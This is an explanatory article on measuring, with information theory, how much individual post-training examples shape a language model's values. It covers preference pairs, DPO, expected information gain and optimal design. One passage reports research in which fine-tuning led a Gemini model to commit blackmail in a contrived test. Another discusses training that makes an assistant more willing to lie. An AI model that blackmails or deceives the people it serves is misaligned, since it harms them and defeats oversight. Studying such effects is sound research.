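# Which training examples most determine a model's values, measured by information theory

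## What it means for an example to determine a model's values

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two stages. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of answering questions. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant using a much smaller set of examples, from thousands to millions. Developers intend some of those examples to determine the assistant's values, which are the stable preferences and dispositions that show in its choices, such as whether it tells a user an unwelcome truth.

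Training examples do not contribute equally to a model's values. Some repeat what the model already does, some concern only the layout of an answer, and some change how the model behaves on questions that are not in the training set. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty in bits, offers several ways to quantify an example's contribution. These methods can rank examples differently because they use different definitions of a value and of what it means for an example to determine one.

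### How training turns examples into dispositions

Suppose a user sends an assistant her first novel, says it took her three years, and asks whether it is ready for literary agents. It isn't ready, because the middle third repeats itself. One reply tells her so and suggests cuts. Another calls the book wonderful and urges her to send it today. A preference pair is a prompt with two replies and a label marking the better one, and the pair in this example sets honesty against comfort. Many pairs have much less at stake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) compares a curt reply and a warm reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation, and the two give nearly the same advice.

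Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only one reply to each prompt. A developer writes or picks the answer the assistant ought to give, and training adjusts the network's parameters to maximise log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the reply and π the model's probability. Lambert explains that this is the same objective as in pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss. If the developer picks the honest reply, the model becomes more likely to write those sentences to that novelist. Because the same parameters serve every prompt, it also becomes somewhat more likely to write similar sentences to other people, and this spillover turns the example into a disposition. Nothing in the example marks flattery as wrong, so the flattering reply loses probability only because the honest one gains it.

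A reward model learns from the comparison itself. Developers take a language model, usually the one that SFT produced, and attach a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply, the reward r(x, y). To fit it they need an assumption about how rewards give rise to labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

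P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by two points has an 88% probability. Training the reward model lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the pairs. Users don't interact with the reward model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

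Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, treats the language model as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model before this stage, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that training can minimise directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order. The model and its reference are identical at first, so every pair has a weight of one half. A pair's weight then falls as the model learns to rank it correctly. The loss falls when the gap between the two replies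 widens, even if both become less likely. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more. Training on a pair whose chosen reply is honest can therefore make the model less likely to write that particular reply.

### Uncertainty in bits

Measuring what a label contributes requires a learner whose uncertainty can be quantified. For example, an observer might consider two hypotheses about what the labeller of the novel pair rewards. If the labeller puts honesty first, the honest reply leads by two points and has an 88% chance of being chosen. If the labeller puts comfort first, the honest reply trails by two points and has a 12% chance.

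The prior is the observer's probability for each hypothesis before seeing the label, here 50%, and the posterior is the probability after seeing it. Bayes's rule gives the posterior as p(θ | d) = p(d | θ) p(θ) / p(d), where θ is the hypothesis and d is the label. A label favouring the honest reply raises the probability of "honesty first" from 50% to 88%.

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is: H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ). An even split between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. An 88 to 12 split has 0.53 bits.

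Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(θ; d) = H(θ) − H(θ | d), where H(θ | d) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the possible labels. Either label leaves the observer with 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between label and hypothesis is 0.47 bits. Expected information gain, the statistician Dennis Lindley's measure of an experiment, is the same quantity. A label with two possible outcomes provides at most 1 bit, however long the replies are.

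The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(θ) log₂(q(θ) / p(θ)), measures how far one distribution q lies from another, p. If the observer starts out 90% sure that honesty comes first and the label then favours comfort, the 90% drops to 55%, and the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.59 bits. The label the observer expected would have produced only 0.09 bits. The surprising label makes the observer less certain, raising entropy from 0.47 to 0.99 bits. Divergence still captures that the observer has learned something, which a measure based on the drop in entropy would miss. The same formula compares two language models by summing over the replies they might write, and the penalty in reinforcement learning is a divergence of this sort.

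### What "values" can stand for

In the novelist's case, θ was a choice between two hypotheses about a labeller. For a real model, researchers have to decide what θ is, and they have used three quite different definitions.

A model's values can be defined as the parameters of a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a linear version in which the reward is w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt x and reply y, and w is the list of weights on those features. The values are then w, and this definition gives the simplest mathematics. If one feature scored honesty and another comfort, the novel pair would carry information about the difference between those two weights but none about their sum.

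Preference data leave much of the reward undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that a reward model need only rank replies correctly, so a monotonic transformation of the true reward would work as well. The size of a reward is therefore a poor guide to how firmly anyone holds a value. A separate reward model also describes the judge's preferences, which the assistant that users meet may not share.

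A persona is a character that a language model can simulate, with traits that tend to go together. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns many such characters in pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the model's values are the Assistant's traits, and each training example is evidence about the sort of character who would write that reply. In their example, a model that must keep its developer's instructions confidential could either claim not to know them or decline to reveal them. The first reply is untrue, and they predict that training on it will produce an Assistant more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, training a model on false praise for a novel could affect how honestly it answers questions about medicine or money.

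Marks and colleagues compare this process to Bayesian updating, but they think the evidence is too weak to support the strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the model already had. Their account leaves out anything that does not come from the character. For example, post-training might create a mechanism that switches between personas to keep users engaged, even if no single persona had that aim. They say they do not know how complete the account is. The bits are also hard to compute, because nobody has a list of the personas in a large model with a probability for each.

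The third option is to measure behaviour rather than hidden causes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define a model's value on a topic as its average distribution over those stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

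SFT had large, early effects. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, moved it 15 points towards support. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gives similar evidence from production systems. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through SFT alone scored much like the released models on tests of misalignment, refusal and cheating. The team does not extend the finding to other model families.

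In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, preference training on two popular datasets did much less. Across abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO on one of those datasets moved no stance by more than 13 points, although SimPO, a related method, pushed one model 27 points towards support on climate change. They argue this is because the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets differ mostly in style, as Lambert's two replies about the presentation do. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides. When the chosen replies expressed support, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward model did not change it. They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow more movement. So the assistant's behaviour after training can differ a good deal from the preferences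 in the data and in a reward model fitted to them.

A behavioural measure covers only the questions it includes. Counting a model's stances on immigration doesn't show how it would answer the novelist. It also doesn't distinguish a model that is neutral on principle from one that has picked up a noncommittal style, and the two could respond very differently to the next question.

### Three questions in the word "determine"

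Someone choosing which pairs to send to annotators wants to know, before seeing the labels, how much to expect each pair to reduce uncertainty about the values. This expected reduction is an average over the possible labels, and it depends on the learner's prior.

After training, leave-one-out measures show how far the finished model is from the one that the same procedure would have produced without the example. This distance depends heavily on the rest of the training set, since removing an example with many near-copies hardly changes the model.

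An auditor who has found a bad behaviour usually wants to know whether it would vanish if a particular example, or a group of examples, had been left out of training. An example can change a model considerably in ways unrelated to the behaviour, or make the behaviour more likely without being necessary for it.

The observer from earlier can stand in for a model to show how the answers differ. The prior is again 50-50, and the training set consists of two pairs, the novel and a business plan with a fatal flaw. Both labels favour the honest reply. Before labelling, the novel pair has an expected value of 0.47 bits. After both labels, the observer is 98% sure that honesty comes first. Without the novel pair it would have been 88% sure, and the divergence between those two end states is about 0.1 bits. If the observer acts on whichever hypothesis is more probable, it gives the honest reply in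 both cases, so removing the novel pair changes nothing that a user could see. Removing only the business plan has the same result, but removing both returns the observer to 50-50, so the two pairs together are the entire cause of the behaviour even though neither is necessary on its own.

Something similar happens in large models. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 project, with replies from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Olmo's own data. The model trained on Gemini's replies tended to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario, while the one trained on Olmo's did not. The researchers then identified 540 prompts on which at least one of the two replies involved role-play. Using Gemini's replies on those prompts and Olmo's on the rest was enough to produce the blackmail,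 and the reverse mixture eliminated it. But deleting the 540 prompts from the Gemini version barely changed the blackmail rate.

Using Olmo's replies in those places gave the model evidence of a different disposition, whereas deletion left the other 9,460 Gemini replies to make up for the missing ones. Google DeepMind does not establish whether the remaining replies did this by implying a whole character or by showing milder traces of the same behaviour. Besides the replies to the role-play prompts, Gemini's replies to just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request also raised the blackmail rate, with Olmo's replies used for all the rest.

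## Expected information gain

A developer who has 50,000 unlabelled preference pairs but can afford to label only 5,000 must choose which ones to label before seeing any answers. Lindley published a measure for such choices in 1956. He adapted it from Claude Shannon's measure of information in communication theory and intended it for scientific experiments, especially those meant to add to knowledge rather than to reach a decision. In preference labelling, the experiment is a question to a labeller and the outcome is the label y. The unknown θ is the labeller's values, represented by the parameters of a reward function.

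### Two forms of the same quantity

In this notation, the expected information gain (EIG) of a query is the prior entropy minus the average entropy left after updating:

The expected information gain (EIG) of a training example is EIG = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y) H(θ | y), where H is entropy, p(y) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(y | θ), and the likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of label y under hypothesis θ.

If the reward gap in the novelist's pair is 2.2 points instead of 2, a labeller who puts honesty first chooses the honest reply with probability 0.9, and one who puts comfort first chooses it with probability 0.1. With an even prior over the two kinds of labeller, either label makes one kind 90% likely and the other 10%. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

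The same number comes out of a calculation in terms of the label:

EIG = H(y) − Σ_θ p(θ) H(y | θ).

H(y) is the predictive entropy, the observer's uncertainty about which reply the labeller will choose. For the novel pair, each reply has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so H(y) is one bit. Labellers are inconsistent, so an observer who knew this labeller's values would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. Subtracting gives 0.53 again. The two forms agree because both are rearrangements of Σ p(θ, y) log₂ [p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y))]. The ratio inside the logarithm equals p(θ | y) / p(θ), which gives the form in terms of values, and also p(y | θ) / p(y), which gives the form in terms of the label.

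*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) showed why the label form is more practical. Working with entropies of θ requires computing a new posterior for every candidate pair and every possible answer, and then the entropy of each posterior, which may cover a great many parameters. The label form needs only the current posterior and the entropies of a two-way choice, although even the current posterior is hard to obtain for a large model.

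Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe the gain in terms of forecasts. An observer states a probability for each hypothesis and is scored by the logarithm of the probability stated for the true one. With an even prior, the score is log₂ 0.5 = −1. After the novel pair's label, it is log₂ 0.9 nine times in ten and log₂ 0.1 otherwise, which averages −0.47. The expected score therefore rises by 0.53 bits, which is the expected information gain.

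### The one-bit ceiling

The gain cannot exceed H(y), because H(y | θ) cannot be negative, and a label with two possible outcomes has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of entropy. A comparison yields the full bit only if the observer thinks both labels are equally likely and the labeller's values completely determine the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, values never completely determine the label, because no finite difference in reward gives a probability of exactly 1. If the reward gap for the novel pair were 4.6 points, the labeller would choose the same response 99% of the time, and the gain would rise to 0.92 bits.

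For this reason, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) lists noisy, binary labels among the obstacles to reward modelling. Identifying one of a million equally likely reward functions takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 20 comparisons, or at least 38 if no comparison provides more information than the novel pair. Asking a labeller to rank four replies can provide up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. These figures limit how much an answer can reveal about the labeller, not how far a training step on that answer moves a network's parameters.

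The one-bit limit applies to the average over possible labels, and a single label can bring more. The gain from a label y is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, D(p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ)). *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) instead defines this gain as the drop in entropy. Both definitions give the same average, because the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of their labels, average to the prior. Unlike the divergence, however, the drop in entropy for a single label can change when continuous parameters are written on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one.

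By Bayes's rule, seeing label y can make a hypothesis at most 1/p(y) times as probable as it was, so the realised gain is at most log₂(1/p(y)). Less likely labels can therefore yield larger gains. Suppose the observer is already 95% sure that honesty comes first and asks about a starker pair, on which either kind of labeller follows their values 99% of the time. The observer gives the flattering reply a 5.9% chance of winning. If it wins, the probability of "comfort first" rises from 5% to 84%, a realised gain of 3.0 bits. If it loses, as the observer expects, the gain is 0.07 bits. The expected gain, which weights these two gains by their probabilities, is 0.24 bits.

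A high realised gain does not prove that the label is sound. In this example, there is still a 16% chance that the labeller puts honesty first and chose out of character, and a misclick would produce the same 3-bit gain.

### Uncertain labels and informative ones

Without the subtraction, choosing the pairs with the least predictable labels can favour pairs that reveal nothing about a labeller's values. In the layout pair, both replies to the novelist are honest and differ only in their line breaks, so either kind of labeller picks at random. In the medicine pair, someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, and one reply gives a correct warning while the other gives false reassurance. A labeller who puts honesty first chooses the warning with probability 0.95, and one who puts comfort first chooses it with probability 0.85, since few people want a stranger to be harmed. The medicine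 pair's label is more predictable than the layout pair's, but only the medicine label helps distinguish the two kinds of labeller.

| Pair | Probability of one reply, honesty first | Probability of the same reply, comfort first | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy given the values (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Layout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
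| Medicine | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Ranking by predictive entropy places the layout pair equal with the novel pair, even though the layout pair's label gives no information about the labeller's values. It also places the layout pair above the medicine pair, whose label gives a little.

Choosing the query with the most uncertain outcome is called maximum entropy sampling. Houlsby and colleagues point out that it was designed for regression problems in which every measurement is equally noisy. In those problems the subtracted term is the same for all candidates, so dropping it doesn't change which one is chosen. Preference labels are noisier for some pairs than for others, and in classification problems of that kind the rule can repeatedly select the noisiest cases. Houlsby and colleagues call selection by expected gain "Bayesian active learning by disagreement" because it favours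 queries on which the observer is unsure of the answer while each hypothesis assigns high probability to a different one.

Disagreement requires more than one hypothesis. A single reward model predicts 50% for any pair whose replies it scores equally, whether the labeller would choose at random or has a firm preference that the model hasn't learned. The entropy sampling that Shen and colleagues describe picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, so it can't distinguish these cases.

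The medicine pair also shows that an important pair can have very low gain. A developer may care more about drug warnings than about novels and may want many such examples in the training set. But this pair gives almost no information about which value the labeller puts first, because both kinds of labeller mostly give the same answer.

### The gain from a set of pairs

After learning the novel pair's label, the observer asks about the business plan with the fatal flaw, for which the probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1. One hypothesis already has a probability of 90%, so the chance that the new label agrees with the old one is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The predictive entropy is 0.68 bits, and subtracting 0.47 leaves a gain of 0.21 bits. A third pair of the same kind would add 0.12 bits on average. The running totals of 0.53, 0.74 and 0.86 bits approach but cannot exceed the observer's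 initial uncertainty of 1 bit.

Adding gains in this way relies on the chain rule:

I(θ; y₁, …, yₙ) = I(θ; y₁) + I(θ; y₂ | y₁) + … + I(θ; yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Rainforth and colleagues note that the sum holds step by step only if the observer updates beliefs about every unknown in the model, including those of no interest in themselves. The chain rule fixes the total, but each example's share depends on which examples came before it. If the business plan had come first, it would have had the 0.53 bits and the novel 0.21.

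A measure is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding an item to a set never increases the measure more than adding the item to a subset would. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that information gain is submodular when the observations are independent given the unknown θ. A new label y adds H(y | earlier labels) − H(y | θ). Extra earlier labels never raise the first term on average, and conditional independence keeps the second fixed.

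Without that condition, labels can provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. Krause and Guestrin give the example of two fair coins and the question of whether they landed differently. Seeing one coin gives no information about the answer, but seeing both determines it. Something similar happens if θ is whether two annotators hold the same values and each annotator's answer reveals their values. One answer then provides 0 bits about θ, and both together provide 1 bit.

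Greedy selection starts with the pair that has the largest gain, then repeatedly adds the pair that increases the total gain most. With diminishing returns and labels that cost the same, the resulting set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain of the best set of that size. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP. The gain is calculated under the observer's own assumptions, including that labels are independent given the values. If annotators share a misunderstanding of the instructions, that assumption is false, and the calculation overstates what their labels reveal.

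A developer can also wait for each label before choosing the next pair. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces the greedy version of this procedure to Lindley, who suggested repeatedly running the experiment with the highest expected gain until the total reached a preset amount. It also describes cases in which the best sequence starts with a modest gain to allow larger ones later. With the two annotators, for example, a greedy observer would choose any query worth 0.02 bits over either of the two answers, even though those answers together are worth one bit. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection is nearly optimal for some problems with persistent noise if the noisy answers remain distinguishable enough. If they are not, greedy selection can fail to pick informative tests at all.

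Greedy selection can be especially wasteful when only part of θ matters. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) consider n equally likely hypotheses and n tests, each of which detects one hypothesis. Suppose the hypotheses are 100 accounts of a labeller's values, only one of which condones deception, and the developer only wants to know whether that one is true. The test for that account would settle the question. But every test provides the same expected information about which of the 100 accounts is true, so a greedy observer may run the tests in any order and need about 50 on average.

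Measuring the gain about deception alone would solve this case. Golovin and colleagues show that in other cases it still needs on the order of n / log n times as many tests as the best policy, because some tests are useful only in combination. Their alternative scores a test by how many pairs of hypotheses from different classes it distinguishes, weighted by probability. That score does have diminishing returns, and the expected number of tests is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, where p_min is the smallest prior probability. For 100 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 10.

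### When the prior is wrong

All these figures depend on the prior, and a different prior can reverse a ranking. In *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, Go and Isaac (2022) imagine a doctor with two blood tests for a condition. The first almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive for half of healthy patients. The second is wrong 18.4% of the time, both for patients who have the condition and for those who don't. If the doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an expected gain of 0.31 bits. The first test has the higher expected gain when that chance is above 50%, and the second does when it is below.

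They argue that a cautious doctor would choose the balanced test, whose gain varies less as the prior shifts. Their general method scores each experiment by its lowest gain over all priors within a divergence ε of the stated one. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they minimise a linear approximation that is off by at most ε and takes little more computation than an ordinary estimate of the gain.

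An overconfident prior can also keep the observer from asking the question that would correct it. Suppose the observer is 99% sure that the labeller puts honesty first, but the labeller actually puts comfort first. Three labels in a row for the flattering reply, on pairs like the novel, would be enough to raise the probability of "comfort first" from 1% to 88%. But the observer expects only 0.02 bits from the novel pair, about as much as from the medicine pair under an even prior, so it may choose other pairs to label. With this labeller, the actual gain from the novel pair would average 0.14 bits, more than five times what the observer expected.

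### When the true values are not among the hypotheses

No number of labels can correct a prior that assigns the truth a probability of zero. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that in such cases the posterior concentrates on the available hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true source of the data. The observer becomes more certain as labels arrive, much as if one of the hypotheses were true.

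A labeller might care about neither honesty nor comfort and pick the longer reply 90% of the time. Suppose the observer asks this labeller about ten pairs in which the honest reply is longer because it explains what to fix. On average, nine of the ten labels will favour honesty, and that result moves the odds from even to 43 million to one in favour of "honesty first". The observer's uncertainty falls by almost the full bit, and the labels match what "honesty first" predicted. If the honest replies were shorter, the same labeller would convince the observer that comfort comes first.

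The choice of pairs therefore matters more when the hypotheses are wrong. Expected gain uses the hypotheses both to select the data and to interpret it, and Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) argue in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that errors can enter at both steps. They divide a fitted model's prediction error into three parts. The first is the gap between the truth and the best available hypothesis, which no choice of data can close. The second is the gap between that hypothesis and the fitted one. The third is an interaction between the two gaps, which makes the total error larger or smaller depending on whether they point in the same direction.

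Expected gain does not account for whether data resemble the cases the model will later face, or whether they make the two gaps offset each other. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a selection rule with terms for both did better than rules that selected only for informativeness. Rainforth and colleagues give an extreme case from linear regression, where the expected gain about the coefficients is always highest at the ends of the input range. An observer who always samples where the gain is highest never samples the middle, and so cannot discover that the relationship is curved.

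Learning less from each label is a partial defence. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat design as a game in which an adversary may distort the observer's model by a limited amount. The best response is to raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating. With α at 0.5, the novel pair's label moves the observer from 50% to 75% instead of 90%, and their robust version of the gain is 0.32 bits instead of 0.53. The ten misleading labels would then produce odds of about 6,600 to one, which are far less extreme but still favour a false hypothesis. The observer also has to choose α in advance, based on how trustworthy the model is. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a different loss function. Its method can match standard design when the model is right and tends to beat it when the model is wrong.

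Another approach is to look for signs that none of the hypotheses fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns from people who push it towards the motion they want. A person might want cups kept close to the table, but the robot's list of possible objectives might leave out distance from the table. Standard methods would still treat the push as evidence for one of the listed objectives. Bobu's team also estimated how consistently the person acts on any of those objectives. A low estimate suggests that the list is missing something the person wants.

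The warning depends on varied evidence. If the honest reply were longer in only half of the ten pairs, the labels would split about evenly and the estimated consistency would fall towards zero, but the estimate stays high when the honest reply is longer in all ten. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can still explain what a person has done so far even though the person may want something outside the robot's list. They expect the problem to grow as the hypotheses become more flexible, and they tested the method only on motion planning with small sets of objectives.

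*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for experiments that are likely to expose a faulty model. Expected gain can also identify these experiments once someone has thought of the missing hypothesis. For example, an observer who gives equal probability to "honesty first" and "longer reply first" gains nothing from a pair whose honest reply is longer, because both hypotheses predict the same label with probability 0.9. The observer gains 0.53 bits from a pair whose honest reply is shorter. The two pairs had the same score when the only hypotheses were honesty and comfort.

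## Optimal design for preference comparisons

The observer in the earlier examples had only a few hypotheses to consider. The reward model here represents a labeller's values as the weights w of a linear reward, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), with one weight for each feature of a reply. There are often thousands of weights, and each can take any value, so nobody can list the hypotheses and update each one. Statisticians who plan experiments instead use one matrix, the Fisher information, to summarize what a set of comparisons would reveal about all the weights, and they look for the comparisons that make this matrix large.

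### The information in a pair

For replies A and B to the same prompt x, let z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) be the difference in their features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability p = σ(w · z). Let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The log-probability of the label is then y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to w simplifies to (y − p) z. This gradient is the direction and strength of the label's pull on an estimate of w.

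At the true w, these pulls average to zero. The Fisher information is their covariance, which is the average of (y − p)² multiplied by the matrix z zᵀ. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of a two-way outcome, p(1 − p). Labels are independent given w, so the contributions of different pairs add up:

F(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

With many labels, the inverse of F approximates the covariance of the best-fitting weights. Shen and colleagues point out that it also approximates the covariance of the Bayesian posterior, because the prior's influence fades as labels accumulate.

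The factor z zᵀ determines which weights a pair provides information about. Suppose the two features are honesty and tact, and the honest reply to the novelist is one unit more honest and one unit less tactful than the flattering one. Then z = (1, −1), and z zᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the comparison provides no information about the sum of the two weights. Doubling z would quadruple z zᵀ. Two identical replies have z = 0, and *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing them provides no information.

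The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the label is to someone who already knows w. It is 0.25 for evenly matched replies, 0.105 when one reply wins 88% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result gives little information about how good either player is.

The label y does not appear in F, so a developer could compute the information in a pair before paying anyone to label it. But the calculation requires p, which depends on the weights that the labels will be used to estimate.

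### Three criteria

One set of pairs may be better for learning about honesty and another for learning about tact. To choose between them, a developer has to reduce each set's matrix to a single number.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of F, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid for the weights. A-optimal design minimises the trace of the inverse of F, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predicted reward differences for a given list of pairs.

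The criteria can give very different results. For example, an observer might start with a precision (inverse variance) of 100 on the honesty weight and 1 on the tact weight. Each new pair in the table has a feature difference of length one, on either honesty or tact alone, and p(1 − p) is always 0.25. The last column covers predictions for all pairs whose feature difference has length one.

| Labels added | Precision on honesty | Precision on tact | Determinant (D) | Sum of variances (A) | Largest variance (G) |
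|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.010 | 1.00 |
| One tact pair | 100 | 1.25 | 125 | 0.810 | 0.80 |
| 100 honesty pairs | 125 | 1 | 125 | 1.008 | 1.00 |

One tact pair improves the determinant exactly as much as 100 honesty pairs do. Those 100 pairs barely improve the other two criteria, because nearly all the remaining variance is in the tact weight.

The ranking of designs by determinant stays the same if a developer measures honesty in different units, because every determinant changes by the same factor. The sum of variances would instead give more influence to whichever weight had the larger numbers. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality because A-optimality requires inverting the matrix and G-optimality requires a list of the pairs to predict.

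### The equivalence theorem

The D and G criteria lead to the same design once a developer decides on proportions of labels instead of whole numbers of them. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved this for linear regression, in which each measurement has the same noise. Let ξ(z) be the share of measurements that go to pair z, and define

M(ξ) = Σ ξ(z) z zᵀ and d(z; ξ) = zᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ z.

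The quantity d(z; ξ) is proportional to the variance of the prediction for z. By the theorem, three conditions are equivalent when there are k features: ξ maximises the determinant of M, ξ minimises the largest value of d over all candidate pairs, and that largest value equals k.

The proof begins with the average of d over the design's own pairs, which is always k, so the largest d is at least k. If the developer moves a small share of the measurements to some pair z, the log-determinant changes at the rate d(z; ξ) − k. No such move can increase the log-determinant of a D-optimal design, so no pair has a d above k. Because the log-determinant is a concave function of the shares, a design that no small move can improve is the best overall.

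A developer can use the theorem to check whether a design is optimal without comparing it with every other design. Suppose half the labels go to the pair (1, 0), which differs only in honesty, and half to (0, 1), which differs only in tact. For this design, d(z) is twice the squared length of z, so both pairs have a d of 2, the number of features. If the only other candidate pair is (0.6, 0.6), its d is 1.44, which is below 2, so the design is optimal. If that pair is instead (0.8, 0.8), its d is 2.56, and the developer should move some labels to it.

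The shares also limit the variance of a predicted reward difference to 4d/n after n labels, if p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every label. In the case with (0.6, 0.6), 800 labels would reduce the standard error for every candidate pair to 0.1 points or less.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz add that rounding the shares to whole numbers of measurements makes the design worse by only a factor close to one when there are many measurements. With k features, an optimal design never needs more than k(k + 1)/2 distinct pairs, however large the pool. For 100 features, that is 5,050 pairs. The design may require labelling some pairs many times, on the assumption that the repeated labels are independent. Asking the same annotator the same question again would not provide as much information as an independent label.

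### From determinants to bits

The determinant has an exact meaning in bits when labellers give numerical ratings. Suppose a labeller rates how much better reply A is than reply B, and the rating equals w · z plus Gaussian noise with variance s². The observer's prior for w is also Gaussian, with precision matrix Λ (the inverse of its covariance matrix). After the rating, the precision matrix is Λ + z zᵀ/s², whatever the rating is.

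The entropy of a Gaussian distribution over k weights is ½ log₂((2πe)ᵏ / det Λ). Expected information gain is the entropy before the rating minus the entropy after it, and the constants cancel:

EIG = ½ log₂(det Λ_after / det Λ_before) = ½ log₂(1 + zᵀΛ⁻¹z / s²).

The remaining entropy is the same whatever the rating turns out to be, so there is no need to average over possible ratings. The design with the highest expected information gain is therefore the one with the largest determinant, provided the determinant includes the observer's prior precision. The term zᵀΛ⁻¹z is the variance of the observer's belief about the reward difference between the two replies, so the gain depends on the size of this variance relative to the noise in the rating.

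For preference labels, the usual approximation replaces 1/s² with p(1 − p). In the example where precision is 100 for honesty and 1 for tact, the honesty pair multiplies the determinant by 1.0025 and adds 0.002 bits, while the tact pair multiplies it by 1.25 and adds 0.16 bits. A pair of length one that differs equally in both adds 0.09 bits. A second tact pair would add 0.13 bits, and an observer who always chose the pair with the larger gain would label 396 tact pairs before the two precisions were equal. The calculation ignores which value matters more to the developer, but other criteria can target a chosen quantity.

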